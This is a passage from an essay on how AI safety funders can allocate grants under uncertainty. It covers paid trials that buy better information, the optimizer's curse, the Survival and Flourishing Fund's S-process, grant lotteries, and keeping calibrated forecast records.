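A funder can buy better information before committing its whole budget. Suppose it will make one large grant, with no diminishing returns over the size of that grant. Under the narrower prior it would choose C, which has a posterior mean of 6.2. It could first pay for a small trial of B whose result has an error factor of 3.8. Combining this result with the original estimate would halve B's error on a logarithmic scale, reducing the error factor from 10 to 3.16.

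B's evidence would then be as reliable as C's, so the funder would choose B if its combined estimate stayed above C's 20. The funder should expect that estimate to fall well below 20, typically from 100 to about 6, because the prior makes a value near 100 so unlikely. There is still an 18% chance that it stays above 20. In those cases B's new posterior mean averages 9.2, and the funder gains by switching to B. Otherwise it funds C as planned. The expected value of the main grant rises from 6.2 to 6.8.

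The next table compares trials of the three agendas when each trial has the same error factor of 3.8.

| Agenda in the trial | Chance that the main grant changes | Expected value of the main grant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 6.3 | 1% |
| B | 18% | 6.8 | 9% |
| C | 28% | 6.5 | 4% |

A trial of B yields the largest gain because B's posterior is widest, so a result of given accuracy can move it furthest. The estimate for A is already more accurate than the trial. A trial of C is more likely to change the decision, but only because C may lose its lead, in which case the funder switches to an agenda that isn't much better. Halving C's error as well would raise the gain to 10%, slightly more than for B, but would require a trial with an error factor of 1.9.

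With a budget of $10 million, the trial of B is worth up to about $790,000, even if it does no good in itself. If the funder divides the money among all three agendas instead of choosing one, the trial is worth only about $380,000, because B was going to get some money anyway. Under the wider prior, where B ranks first before the trial, the trial is more likely than not to move the grant to C, and it raises the expected value by 15%.

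#### What a trial can't measure

Halving an error on a logarithmic scale means removing three quarters of its variance. If more than a quarter of the variance comes from questions a trial doesn't address, such as whether the danger is real or whether companies would adopt the method, even a perfect result can't halve the error. A trial of a new monitoring method might show whether it detects deception in current models, but not whether it would work on models that don't exist yet. For a mathematical theory of agents, a year of work might reveal little about any of the factors.

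Instead of running a new trial, a funder could choose a winner with half of its existing evidence and check it with the other half. This removes the bias but leads to worse choices. In the JOBSTART simulations, Andrews and colleagues found that choosing a site with only half of the data lowered the average effect of the chosen site by more than 25%. It is better to use all of the existing evidence to choose and collect new evidence to check the winner.

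#### Waiting

Trials delay research, which may make it less valuable. If its value falls by 20% a year, as the Center for AI Safety's models assumed, a delay of about four months cancels the benefit of the trial of B. The funder can avoid most of this loss by giving C part of the money immediately and keeping the rest until the result arrives.

Keeping money back also has a risk, because much of the money for AI safety comes from people with large stakes in AI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on a draft thought 10% might be too low. Another suggested that such a crash might matter less than it seems, because funding could also be worth much less in that world.

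AI agents make some trials faster and cheaper. Agents have already beaten experienced researchers at developing some alignment training methods, so before making a large grant, a funder could have agents try to reproduce an agenda's main result or look for a simpler method that does as well. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on models with downloadable weights, which is enough to pay for such trials. But agents work best on problems with a clear score. If a funder tests only what is cheap to test, the estimates for measurable agendas will be more reliable and will shrink less, whether or not those agendas are better.

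### How funders decide in practice

Under what it calls *worldview diversification*, Coefficient Giving divides its money among broad outlooks, such as one that focuses on people alive today and one that gives great weight to the long-term future. It then looks for the best grants within each outlook instead of ranking all its options together. This limits the damage from errors in comparing outlooks. If an estimate of existential risk is a thousand times too high, the error can't draw away the money set aside for malaria. The approach offers less protection among alignment agendas, because they mostly fall under the same outlook. A funder could give theoretical and experimental work separate budgets, but it would have to size those budgets without a common measure.

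Coefficient Giving describes its approach as *hits-based*, meaning it accepts that most of its grants may fail if a few succeed on a large enough scale. That fits with ranking by posterior mean, which counts a small chance of an enormous benefit in full. But such grants rely on the least certain estimates, which the optimizer's curse inflates most. Failures are also weak evidence of whether the funder chose well. If each grant has a 5% chance of success, a funder making 20 good grants has a 36% chance of seeing none succeed.

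#### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closest to the allocation rule described above. In its S-process, several evaluators, called Recommenders, each estimate how much good each additional dollar to each applicant would do. An algorithm then simulates the Recommenders taking turns allocating money, each to the applicant they value most at the margin (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). They discuss the results, revise their figures and run the simulation again. The donor decides how far to defer to each Recommender and can change the final amounts.

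These curves show how differently returns can diminish. The Survival and Flourishing Fund simulated how it would have distributed an extra $5 million or $15 million in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, would have received $780,000 of the first $5 million but only $170,000 of the next $10 million. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have received $220,000 and then $990,000.

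The S-process tends to favour projects that at least one Recommender is excited about over projects that all of them like moderately. This exposes it to the winner's curse. If six Recommenders rate a project with independent errors of typically a factor of 5, the most enthusiastic one will overrate it nearly eightfold on average. The Recommenders take turns, so one who is enthusiastic about everything doesn't direct more money than the others, but a project can still get funded because one Recommender badly overrates it.

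In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund also averaged all its Recommenders' figures to create a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which allocated $3.6 million of the $34.3 million total. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows how much averaging can change a group's grant. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established alignment group, received about $1.6 million from Recommenders in one track, $46,000 from those in another, and nothing from the average. FAR AI, another alignment group, received $676,000 of its $919,000 from the average.

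Which approach is better depends on why Recommenders disagree. Averaging could underrate an exceptional project that one Recommender has the specialist knowledge to recognise, but it is more accurate if the disagreement is mostly noise. A funder could test which approach works better by recording the projects each one favours and later having someone reassess them without knowing which approach favoured which.

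The Survival and Flourishing Fund also makes small "Speculation Grants", usually paid within a month, while a full round takes six to eight months. These grants mainly determine who enters the round, though they could also serve as trials. The fund reports that more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one.

#### Lotteries

Some science funders draw lots among proposals that reviewers can't tell apart. In a *partial lottery*, reviewers reject the weak proposals before the draw and sometimes fund the clearest winners outright. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded its Explorer Grants by lottery for more than a decade, and the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when proposals at the funding line seem equally good.

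A lottery lowers the expected value of the grant if the posterior means still contain useful information. Under the narrower prior, choosing among A, B and C at random would have an expected value of 5.0, 20% less than choosing C. This loss disappears when the means are equal. A lottery also saves the time reviewers would have spent arguing about the order. Exaggeration no longer helps an applicant who is safely inside the group, though it still helps one near the edge.

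Lotteries also produce evidence that ordinary grantmaking can't. Winners and losers differ only by chance, so comparing them later shows what the money achieved. A funder that always picks its favourites can't separate the effect of its grants from the qualities that made it choose those applicants. An alignment funder could reserve a tenth of its budget for a lottery among its mid-ranked applicants, where the expected loss from choosing at random is small. Because research results vary so much, it would need many rounds to measure the effect on rare successes, but it could learn sooner whether funding keeps people in the field or leads to usable methods.

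### A record of forecasts

Much of this depends on an error factor that alignment funders have had to guess. They could start to measure it by writing down, before each decision, an estimate of the agenda's value, an uncertainty range and several predictions that someone can check within a year or two. For a monitoring agenda, the predictions might be a 60% chance that the method beats a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts and a 20% chance that an AI company uses it by a certain date.

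The short-term predictions would give the quickest feedback. If a funder assigns a 20% chance to each of sixty events, about twelve should happen. If fewer than six or more than eighteen do, the funder is probably miscalibrated, unless the events share a cause such as a sudden advance in AI. A commenter on Chen's questions wrote that AI systems are now superhuman at forecasting. A funder could have them make the same predictions to get an inexpensive second opinion on its staff's and applicants' optimism.

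After two or three years, reviewers who hadn't seen the original estimates could re-estimate each agenda's value, and the funder could calculate its error factor from the gaps between the old and new estimates, as suggested earlier for DCP2. If the new estimates were accurate and the true error factor was 10, the factor calculated from 30 reviews would typically fall between about 7 and 14.

Unlike GiveWell's lookbacks, the record should include a random sample of rejected proposals. Rejected alignment researchers often find other funding, and their later work would show whether the funder had underestimated them. When they don't, a reviewer can at least check whether someone else has since made the idea work.

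Nobody can observe a prevented catastrophe, so the record would be most reliable for costs, research success and adoption. A funder could measure its errors on those factors and set a separate, larger error allowance for the rest. If it published both, others could check its error factor before relying on its rankings.
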